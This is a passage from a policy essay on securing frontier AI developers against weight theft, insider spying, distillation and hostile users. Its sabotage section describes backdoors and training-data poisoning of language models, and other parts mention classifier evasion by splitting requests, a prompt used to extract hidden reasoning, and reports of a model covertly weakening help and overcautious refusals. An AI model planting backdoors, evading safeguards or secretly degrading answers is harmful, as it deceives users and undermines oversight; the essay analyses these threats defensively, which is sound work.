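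| SL4 | Leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that protects weights in use, strict isolation |
| SL5 | One of the most capable services on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, guarded sites |

SL4 and SL5 can both mean protection against the same intelligence service. The difference is how badly the service wants the weights. A developer at SL4 is reasonably safe from Chinese or Russian intelligence only until one of them makes stealing the weights a top priority, which becomes more likely as models become more useful to armies and spies. The developer probably would not know that the priority had changed.

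SL5 needs new hardware because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. A developer can protect a stored copy with encryption, but the model runs on thousands of chips, and someone with enough control over those machines could read the weights while they are in use. Confidential computing partly solves this problem. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, decrypts it only inside a protected area, and can prove to another machine which software it is running. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. The experts ranked eighth a tamper-resistant module that would hold the weights and protect them against theft or misuse. Banks already use a smaller device of this kind to store encryption keys, and the keys never leave it.

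Nevo wants public money to take such hardware from the laboratory at least as far as tests of working components in realistic conditions. He also points out that the US government already has technology for resisting tampering and suppressing stray signals, but has been unwilling to share some of it.

According to Nevo, no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones, and finally full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres and operate them with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

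Nevo concedes that security can slow a developer down, so he proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. This seems sensible, because the hardware and buildings take years to prepare, which would be too long in a crisis. But the tools won't protect the weights until they are used, and a developer that waits for proof that its model is dangerous may lose the weights before then.

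### What developers claim

Developers' commitments were well below SL5 when Nevo reviewed them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to meet SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI's published framework contained no concrete security measures, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism much more likely. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. A developer may do more than it promises, so these documents are weak evidence of how secure the companies are in late 2026.

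More recent claims are broader but less precise. In October 2026 OpenAI described its security programme as "designed to protect against a wide range of threat actors", including insiders and nation states, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). On RAND's scale, "nation states" could mean either SL4 or SL5, which assume attacker budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred. OpenAI's description of what the programme is designed to do is also not evidence that it has been tested.

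Outsiders do not yet have an agreed way to check an AI developer's security. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important priority, and specifications for top-level test attacks as the second most cost-effective. Neither would be much needed if a good standard already existed. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, because spies would also read anything they published. But they could show the details to an auditor in confidence and let the auditor publish only the security level reached and the date of the check.

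On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district lies in Silicon Valley, sent letters about the theft of model weights. Unlike a committee's subpoena, a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel an answer. A developer's most informative reply would name the security level it has reached for its strongest model and the outsider who tested that security.

### The Google engineer

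The case of Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, shows how little technical skill an insider needs. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* explains that this got around the software Google used to prevent leaks of confidential files.

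Google confronted Ding in December 2023, seven months after the main series of uploads ended. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* gives the prosecution's account of what followed. Ding told an internal investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. That same week, a colleague scanned Ding's badge three times so that he seemed to be in the office. Ding soon booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented his own start-up to investors at a conference in China.

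Ding travelled to China for business meetings, secretly worked for two companies there and let someone else use his badge. Google could have noticed several of these signs without reading the stolen files. The signs don't prove theft, but together they would have justified a closer look at what he was copying. An insider-threat programme is meant to combine such signs, because otherwise one department sees the travel, another the badge records and a third the file transfers.

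Even if a company detects a theft earlier, it may not be able to recover the files already taken. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, two of whom allegedly took hundreds of files, including Google secrets about Pixel phone processors. Google's systems had flagged one of them, Samaneh Ghandali, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. According to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*, prosecutors say the documents were opened in Iran that December on a personal device associated with her.

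### The recorder at OpenAI

In the second case, a specialist team searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment on 30 September 2026 found an audio recorder behind the television. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

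Prosecutors allege that he placed the recorder on about 28 September. The room had no security camera then, but cameras elsewhere showed him near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He had allegedly used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' whereabouts and meetings with outside partners. Investigators also link him to a chatbot account associated with his wife, which contained questions about building and hiding recording equipment. Footage from 5 October, after OpenAI had removed the device, allegedly showed him entering the room and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag with his identification.

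Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said in the week the charge became public that the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. He promised that the intelligence agencies would keep protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. The connection with the race is weak, because a larger lead does not make a developer more secure and gives spies more to steal.

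Clayton's reference to foreign threats also went beyond the charge, as the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors came closest to alleging it on 18 October, in a filing described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official paid for the flights on which his wife and baby left the day after his arrest. The defence replied that he was working towards American citizenship and had a naturalisation interview in November. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody as a flight risk.

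The espionage theory had weakened by late November. Prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence as saying that prosecutors had "found no new evidence" for those theories. On 24 November Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

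At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. This does not contradict the earlier concession, because an engineer may have such material for his work without having stolen it. As of 25 November the trial was due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay. Until then the recordings are the prosecution's claim, and the public record contains no proof that a foreign government was behind the device.

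Clayton might still be right, since the investigation is unfinished. But he drew a lesson about foreign spying from a case in which prosecutors, six weeks later, could not identify any. A hidden recorder is a serious breach whoever planted it, and saying that instead would have been more careful and given developers the same reason to act.

OpenAI did well to have the room searched, use its models to help trace the device and call in the FBI. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that the company cut the engineer's access to systems and offices in stages and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. This carried a risk, because the longer a suspect keeps any access, the more he can take. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or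 customer data.

The case also suggests some cheap improvements. If executives discuss unreleased technology in one particular room, the company can put a camera at the door, block unused ports and hide the room's calendar from staff who have no reason to be there. Searches also have to be frequent, because if dozens of the 540 recordings really are of company meetings, some were probably made before anyone checked behind the television.

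### Limiting what one employee can do

A developer cannot know which of its employees a foreign intelligence service will approach, so it has to limit the damage that any of them could do. The simplest measure is to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. Most researchers need to run a model or change its training, which they can do through an interface that does not give them the weights.

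Developers can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave their servers. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit is harder to apply to servers that answer customers, because a popular service sends out a great deal of text every day. On those servers, the developer also has to check what the outgoing data contains.

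Logs record who opened what, when and from where. They help only if someone reads them and if the people they describe cannot edit them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) therefore calls for tamper-proof logging, which usually means sending each entry at once to a separate system that the developer's ordinary administrators do not control. Ding's case shows why someone should review the logs by person as well as by file. Each note the engineer made may have looked harmless, but his uploads over a year formed a pattern.

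Two-person approval means that no one can copy or change the weights unless a second authorised person agrees. If one employee in a thousand would help a spy, the chance that both members of a random pair would is one in a million. The risk is higher in practice because pairs are not random. A spy who knows the rule will try to recruit two friends, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge apparently did so as a favour. The rule works better if the second person comes from another team, sees exactly what will be copied and is allowed to refuse without giving a reason.

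### Vetting and foreign staff

Background checks before hiring can catch someone with a false CV or undisclosed ties to a foreign service. They are less useful against the other approaches on RAND's list, such as bribery and extortion, which may begin years after the person was hired. Vetting therefore has to continue during employment. Nevo proposes that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most American security clearances, design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. American nuclear plants check everyone who can enter sensitive areas alone, and supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The checks depend on what the job allows a person to do, and they apply to citizens too.

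Even a good check for spies produces many false alarms. If five of a developer's 5,000 employees worked for a foreign service, a check that flags 80 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of honest employees would flag four spies and about 250 innocent people. Because more than 98 per cent of those flagged would be innocent, a flag can justify a conversation or a temporary limit on access, but not a dismissal.

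Some people want to go further and screen foreign nationals more strictly, or keep them away from the most sensitive work. There is a serious argument for this, because an authoritarian government can threaten a citizen's parents or cancel a passport, but has far less power over someone whose family lives in the United States. Ding is a Chinese national, and Alfozan, if guilty, would be a second example from abroad. But nationality is only a rough measure of how much pressure a government can exert, since an employee who has become an American citizen may still have relatives in China.

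Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy, judging by the best comparison available. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* reports that in 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia and taking bribes for users' private information. Abouammo was an American citizen, so a rule against foreign staff would not have kept him out, though it would have kept out Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi colleague who left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

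Excluding Chinese nationals could severely harm a developer's recruitment. According to MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. The developer would lose some of its best people, many of them probably to competitors. Some of those competitors would be in China and would gain the know-how the developer wanted to protect.

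The Justice Department's China Initiative is the closest thing to a test of a nationality-based approach. It began in November 2018 to combat economic espionage, but came to include cases against many university researchers accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in December 2021. Only about a quarter included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft, and almost 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though others were still awaiting trial or living abroad. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, and a judge had acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee a few months earlier.

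The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its review found no evidence of bias in decisions to prosecute, but the department accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression of bias. In a later survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, Yu Xie and colleagues found widespread fear, which led some to consider leaving and others to avoid federal grants. Frightened people may have been more willing to respond, so the survey could overstate how common the fear was. Such fear also harms security. A Chinese engineer who expects suspicion is less likely to tell his employer that an intelligence officer has contacted his family, and his report might be the only warning the company gets.

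The China Initiative's record is an argument for choosing criteria more closely connected to theft, though not against investigating the targets who were thieves. Ding's secret jobs would have been a better warning than his nationality. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors point to his possible business interests as well as to Saudi contacts. A developer can ask everyone with sensitive access to declare outside work, investments and approaches from foreign officials, and can check the answers. This also makes it easier to comply with American employment law, which generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

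Private counterintelligence briefings are a gentler measure. An officer from the FBI or a similar agency tells staff how foreign services have approached people like them, and whom to call if it happens to them. The briefings serve the same purpose as the Five Eyes warning about fake recruiters, but staff can ask questions. They work best if employees face no bad consequences for reporting an approach, even if they report it late.

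### What the government could supply

Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft, but Nevo gives two reasons for the public to help. A developer bears only part of the harm if its systems are compromised, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. The first reason is stronger for sabotage than for theft, because a company whose weights are stolen has lost something it wanted to sell, whereas a backdoor that a foreign service saves for wartime may not harm the company until then. The second applies to both, and a common security standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage even without government funding.

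Government help with test attacks is probably the best place to start. Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's login, to see how far a spy on the staff could get. Commercial testers cannot legally or practically do all of this. A successful attack would be strong evidence of weakness, since the developer could see exactly how the team got in. The agencies may hold back their best methods to keep them secret, so a failed attack would be weaker evidence of safety.

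Developers have reason to hesitate, because an NSA team that gets into their servers might also see customers' prompts. Foreign customers in particular will not want an American intelligence agency reading theirs. The developer and the NSA would first have to agree in writing on what the team may look at, keep and pass on. The team could also use a copy of the system without customer data, as long as the copy had the same defences.

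Threat data is cheaper to provide. Gekker and colleagues found that better sharing of incidents and intelligence was one of the few ideas the experts ranked near the top for both importance (second) and cost-effectiveness (sixth). Much of the material is classified, so Nevo wants agencies to give key staff at developers security clearances faster. But the United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, which causes problems in companies with many foreign employees. A cleared security chief might learn that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a particular team and be unable to tell the head of that team why its access has changed. Agencies can reduce the problem by putting an instruction such as "replace these devices" below the tearline, in the part of the report that the chief may share.

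The government could also audit software. A large developer may depend on billions of lines of code, much of it written by others. Nevo proposes that the NSA and CISA share their techniques for finding flaws in this code, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop ways to rewrite vulnerable programs without changing what they do. This would also benefit hospitals and banks that run the same code, so public spending on it is easier to justify than spending on a guarded data centre for a profitable company.

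The case for the data centre depends on how strategically important the models become. Tal Feldman, Kevin Xiao and Ibrahim Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to business. If that is right, the data centre's cost of a few tens of billions of dollars is modest by the standards of defence spending. But if weights keep losing most of their value within a year or so as new models replace them, a site that takes several years to build is harder to justify, unless it houses each new generation of models in turn. The feasibility study and the small pilot sites are worth paying for in either case, because they would show what the large version would cost and how much it would slow research.

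The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put first a national deterrence strategy that tells other states how Washington would respond if they stole or sabotaged important AI systems. Deterrence works poorly against a theft that nobody notices or can trace to a particular government, so the strategy would depend on the same logs and intelligence as the other measures.

### Sabotage and hidden backdoors

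A spy who infiltrates an AI developer might change the model instead of copying it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Developers can usually notice sabotage because the model's test scores fall, but subversion is harder to detect. An attacker could train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure software for everyone except a certain government contractor, whose programs would contain small, plausible mistakes.

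An attacker may be able to sabotage a model without breaking in, because models learn from huge amounts of public text and anyone can publish text. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious passages in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 then learned from them, and users could exploit them to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and a backdoor that avoids detection during months of testing is harder to plant than a simple one. Banerjee and Aarne still think the number of documents needed may not grow with the model, in which case a larger training set would make them harder to find. They also concede that states are unlikely to attempt sabotage at present, since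 AI is not yet essential to weapons.

Measures against theft only partly protect a model from tampering. Two-person approval and tamper-proof logs make it harder for an insider to alter the weights, but limits on outgoing data don't stop anyone from putting data in. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers also record where all training data came from, examine finished models for suspicious behaviour and monitor them in use, because no test can prove that a backdoor is absent. A developer that finds a backdoor can retrain from an earlier version of the model, which works if the attacker altered the weights directly. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the retrained model will learn the same backdoor unless the developer first finds and removes the poisoned documents.

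## Identifying hostile users and reporting them

A developer that perfectly protects its model weights and staff can still sell access to a spy. People trying to copy a model need accounts too, so measures that act on accounts can help against both spying and copying, though most work better against copying.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | ID document, selfie, company registration | A person or firm tied to the account | Resellers, borrowed or false identities |
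| Regional limits | Location, payment details, ownership | Refusal of customers from some countries | Relays that hide the location |
| Restricted functions | Vetting of the customer, content of the request | Strongest cyber abilities kept for trusted users | Harmless-looking requests, dishonest partners |
| Detection of unusual use | Volume, timing and content of requests | A list of suspicious accounts | Quiet spies, busy honest customers |
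| Comparison across providers | Technical traces from several companies | Links between accounts | Legal doubts, mistakes that spread |
| Account closure | Result of an investigation | End of access | Replacement accounts |
| Report to government | Findings about a user | A lead for investigators | Too many reports, or too late |

### Checking identities

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove who they were. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described this as a first for a major chatbot and said it might be unpopular. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also occasionally asks users for government ID.

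According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who signs up for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

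These checks make copying more expensive because a copier needs so many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once. If each account needed a different face and document, and people rented out their identities for a hypothetical $20 each, the network would pay more than $400,000. A large AI company could afford that, but it would struggle to replace closed accounts within hours, which copiers do now.

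A spy may need only one account, and an intelligence service can get a real passport in a false name from its own government. An identity check confirms that a state issued the passport, so it offers little protection when that state is the adversary. It will still catch careless contractors, who make up a good part of the published cases.

Resellers are a problem for both purposes, because a reseller can pass the check with its own documents and then send other people's requests. Hostile groups also automate registration. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6201, a China-linked group, try to use a script that registers premium accounts, gets past the puzzles and text-message codes meant to block automated sign-ups, and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Google suggests that developers analyse network data associated with services that pool access to several models. Developers could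 also require authorised resellers to identify their customers, though grey-market resellers would ignore the rule.

### Limits on location and on dangerous functions

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Users can get around a simple location check by relaying their requests through another country. The ban probably also helps those trying to copy Claude, because ordinary Chinese customers have to use resellers, and their requests make the copying traffic harder to detect.

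Developers can also restrict what an account may do. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software. The public got Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, programs that check requests for forbidden subjects. If a classifier flags a request in the Claude app, a less capable model answers instead and the app tells the user. API customers get a refusal with a stated reason by default.

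This approach does not depend on knowing who the user is, so a false passport doesn't defeat it. Its weakness is that a spy can divide an attack into requests that look routine to a classifier, as GTG-1002's operators did. Honest security staff also run into refusals. Anthropic said it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

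Vetting suits the strongest functions best because few customers need them. Even the Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, which opposes broad identity checks, accepts them for a small group of partners with early access to the most capable systems. A vetted partner could still employ a spy, so the developer has to monitor these accounts too.

### Finding suspicious accounts

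The agencies' September 2026 advisory gives developers several warning signs of copying. An account may run day and night without pause, or a new subscription may reach its maximum usage almost at once. Groups of accounts may also act in coordination or suddenly change their identifying details.

Developers often can't identify a hostile user from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers could send. The company became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

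Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of these, less than one per cent, so volume alone would have been a poor guide to hostile users. Its accounts stood out because they shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronised pattern. Anthropic then used data attached to the requests to trace them to particular DeepSeek researchers. Similar data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, another of the three companies.

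Spying is usually harder to detect from patterns of use. The operator who approached Uyghurs in Syria needed a few long conversations, which a developer could recognise only by their content. Constant activity is also becoming a weaker sign of hostile use as honest customers leave AI agents running overnight.

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in staff vetting, because a popular service has millions of honest customers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to spies, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 95 spies' accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. If the developer closed them all automatically, it would shut out about 105 honest customers for every spy.

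Further evidence greatly improves the odds. Suppose an investigator examines the flagged customers' payment details and network addresses, and this check catches 90 per cent of the spies and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest customers among them. About 86 spies and 100 honest customers remain, which is close to even. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because if both react to heavy use at odd hours, the same honest customers will fail both.

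Reviewing all 10,100 accounts at 20 minutes each would take about 3,400 hours, or a year's work for two people. A company with 10 million accounts can afford two reviewers. The 14 or so spies who pass one of the checks are a harder problem, because they are probably the most careful.

### Comparing signals and closing accounts

A copier who sends 300 requests a day to each of four developers may look ordinary to all of them. If the developers compare network addresses, payment patterns and timing, they can see that one customer is making 1,200 requests a day. They can do much of this without exchanging anyone's conversations. Anthropic identified who was behind some of the February campaigns partly through industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

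Comparison can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly puts a customer on a shared list and the others close that customer's accounts too, the customer loses access to most of the leading models at once. Developers would do better to treat a shared signal as a reason to check their own evidence. Legal uncertainty about sharing makes this caution more likely, but also keeps developers from sharing useful signals.

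Closing an account ends that user's access and, if the developer acts early, may interrupt an attack. It also alerts the spy and leaves the developer unable to observe the operation. An agency may therefore prefer the developer to leave the account open and watch it. While they watch, the spy may be stealing a third party's email, which harms that party rather than the agency or the developer. Unless they can protect the victim in some other way, closing the account and warning the victim should take priority over gathering intelligence.

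### Secretly weaker answers

The agencies also suggested that developers leave the accounts of suspected copiers open but give these users less useful answers. Help Net Security describes methods that include shortening the model's reasoning, reaching the correct answer by different routes, varying the style and switching the account to a weaker model without telling the user. Developers can also add controlled random noise to answers.

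Copiers particularly want a model's reasoning, because a student model trained on the steps can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Developers usually hide the full reasoning, partly for this reason, and copiers try to extract it, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. If the developer shortens the steps or makes them inconsistent, the student model has less of a method to imitate.

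Defences against copying can also make a model's answers less useful to honest customers. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests nine defences and finds none that protects strongly while doing little harm to users. Removing the reasoning from answers made them less useful for training a copy on reasoning tasks, but also less useful to customers with the same tasks. Deliberately corrupting answers was worse still, because it harmed users sooner than it degraded the copied model.

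A developer can avoid much of this harm by altering answers only for suspected accounts, so the remaining harm depends on how often it suspects the wrong people. Flagged accounts would be more likely to be hostile if the detector were looking for copiers rather than spies. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February. If copiers held that many of the 10 million accounts, the same detector would flag 22,800 of them, and about seven in ten flagged accounts would be hostile. It would still flag about 10,000 honest customers, who would not know that they were paying for a weaker product.

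Altered answers may also fail against a well-funded copier. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model words its answers so that another model trained on them learns less. Whether the method counted as effective depended on what they assumed about how many queries the attacker could make, what other training data they had and how they used the API. Such a copier could, for instance, ask the same question several times and keep the best answer. The researchers warn that vague assumptions can create a false sense of security when companies use such defences to satisfy regulators.

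Customers' reactions to hidden limits are easier to predict. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, its documentation said the model would, without telling users, give less effective help with building frontier AI models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After a day of protest from researchers, including some who usually support the company, it apologised and made the limits visible. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which exempted distillation attempts from the secrecy. Anthropic, which had campaigned against copying, had therefore chosen to make its measures against distillation visible three months before the agencies recommended hiding such measures.

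Secrecy also makes ordinary failures look suspicious. In November, in a dispute unrelated to distillation, the head of Keeper, a matchmaking start-up, accused Claude of secretly sabotaging the company's code. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, an Anthropic employee put some of the reported behaviour down to "overcaution" and denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. Such denials will be less convincing from a developer that does secretly weaken some customers' answers.

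The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes that affect them. A developer must first recognise these people, which can be difficult because, as SecureWorld points out, a benchmarking project can look much like copying. Hidden alterations therefore seem defensible only after a person has used several kinds of evidence to confirm the copying. A developer that only suspects copying could slow the account or ask for identification, since the customer can see and contest either step. Anthropic planned something similar in June for accounts it had flagged but not banned. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the account owners would be able to appeal by showing ID.

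### What developers report now

Developers appear to report suspected spies voluntarily. Anthropic shares technical indicators of copying with other developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities", and it told authorities about GTG-1002. Google works with law enforcement "when appropriate". Outsiders can't tell from either phrase what would trigger a report or how soon it would be made, so two developers with the same evidence might differ on whether to report it.

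Anthropic is stricter with identity documents. It says that it and its fraud-prevention partners will disclose them to outsiders only in response to valid legal process, such as a court order. An early report could therefore include a suspicious network address but not the passport submitted for the account.

American law also limits voluntary reports. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars email and cloud providers from voluntarily giving customers' messages to the government. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury and for protecting the provider's own rights or property. Copying the provider's model fits the second exception more easily than spying on someone else does, although the government may care more about the spying. It is unsettled how far the act covers conversations with an AI model. Companies that share technical threat data can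 rely on CISA 2015 while it remains in force.

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI providers to act against users who do anything illegal, report them to the authorities and keep the records. Chinese law makes much political speech illegal, so this rule can also expose dissidents. A democratic government that wants reports about spies would have to write a much narrower rule.

### What a reporting duty would have to define

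The threshold for reporting a user matters most. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which works reasonably well because the material itself is illegal. Requests to an AI model are seldom so clear. In Cato's example, a user testing a rural hospital's defences and another working for a ransomware gang could send identical prompts asking for help in mapping a network's exposed services.

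If the law required a report for every automatic flag, the hypothetical developer would send about 10,100 reports, more than 99 per cent of them about innocent people. It would be better to require a report only when a human investigator concludes, from at least two kinds of evidence, that the user is probably working for a foreign state. The law would need to define "probably" as a percentage, or cautious lawyers would report every doubtful case.

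Requiring companies to report too much can hinder investigators, as US banking shows. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Cato cites a year in which the wider system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one per 100,000 reports. This comparison somewhat understates the reports' value, because other agencies also use them and they may deter some criminals from using banks. But Congress found in 2001 that the volume of reports was interfering with law enforcement.

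The deadline for reporting a hostile user should start when the investigator reaches a conclusion, because a company cannot report activity it does not yet understand. Banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it. Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days, so a 30-day limit would be too long for an active intrusion. If a victim is at immediate risk, a developer could send a brief notice within a day or two and a fuller report later.

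Much of a developer's report to an agency can be account identifiers, network addresses, the likely targets and how confident the developer is in its judgement. The agency rarely needs every conversation on the account at the start, and if it wants them later, it can explain why to a judge.

The FBI is the natural agency to receive reports of a suspected spy in the United States because it can investigate there, but an NSA analyst may be better placed to recognise a foreign group. One office could receive the reports and pass them on under published rules, so that developers need not guess which agency to call. Choosing a recipient is harder when the customer is foreign. A British company, for example, may not want an American developer to report it to American intelligence when the matter belongs with the NCSC.

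### Privacy and the Fourth Amendment

People give AI models medical questions, draft contracts and unfinished journalism, so a search for spies also exposes much private information. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches but not private ones. If a developer reads prompts to enforce its own terms and finds a spy, it can usually tell the government without a constitutional problem, though statutes may still prevent it.

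A company's search counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it did, several federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company mainly meant to help the police or to serve its own ends. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules permitted railways to give certain workers drug and alcohol tests but did not require it. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed legal barriers to them, encouraged them and wanted access to the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable on safety grounds.

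The agencies' September advice probably does not make developers government agents, because they were already looking for copiers for commercial reasons. But if the FBI named an account and asked a developer to read six months of its conversations, the developer would very likely be an agent, and the FBI would normally need a warrant for anything it could not lawfully search itself. The same applies to a developer that leaves an account open at the FBI's request to watch it.

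A statutory duty falls somewhere between these cases. The law on child abuse material requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search. Appeals courts have generally held that this duty alone does not turn providers into government agents. A law that required developers to scan every conversation for spying would be much harder to defend. It also matters who receives the reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court held that the national clearinghouse for child abuse reports was itself a government entity or agent when it opened a user's email. A clearinghouse for AI threats might face the same limits on searches, even if a private organisation ran it.

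In a criminal case, courts usually remedy an unlawful search by barring prosecutors from using the evidence. This does little for an intelligence officer in Beijing, who will probably never stand trial in the United States. The Supreme Court also held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a foreigner's property abroad. Fourth Amendment protection therefore matters most to people in the United States, including honest customers whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

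Cato also has practical objections. If developers had to record which customers do security work, the records would show which companies had unrepaired flaws, and a thief could use them as a list of targets. Security researchers and journalists might also stop asking how attacks work, or move to models that no American developer can monitor. These are real drawbacks, and identity checks create another store of sensitive data. Users have already complained about Persona's retention of data.

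Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. Stronger cybersecurity is useful against spies, but penalties and enforcement have little force against people whom American courts cannot reach. Cato raises the same limit when it argues that identification rules would be hard to enforce abroad.

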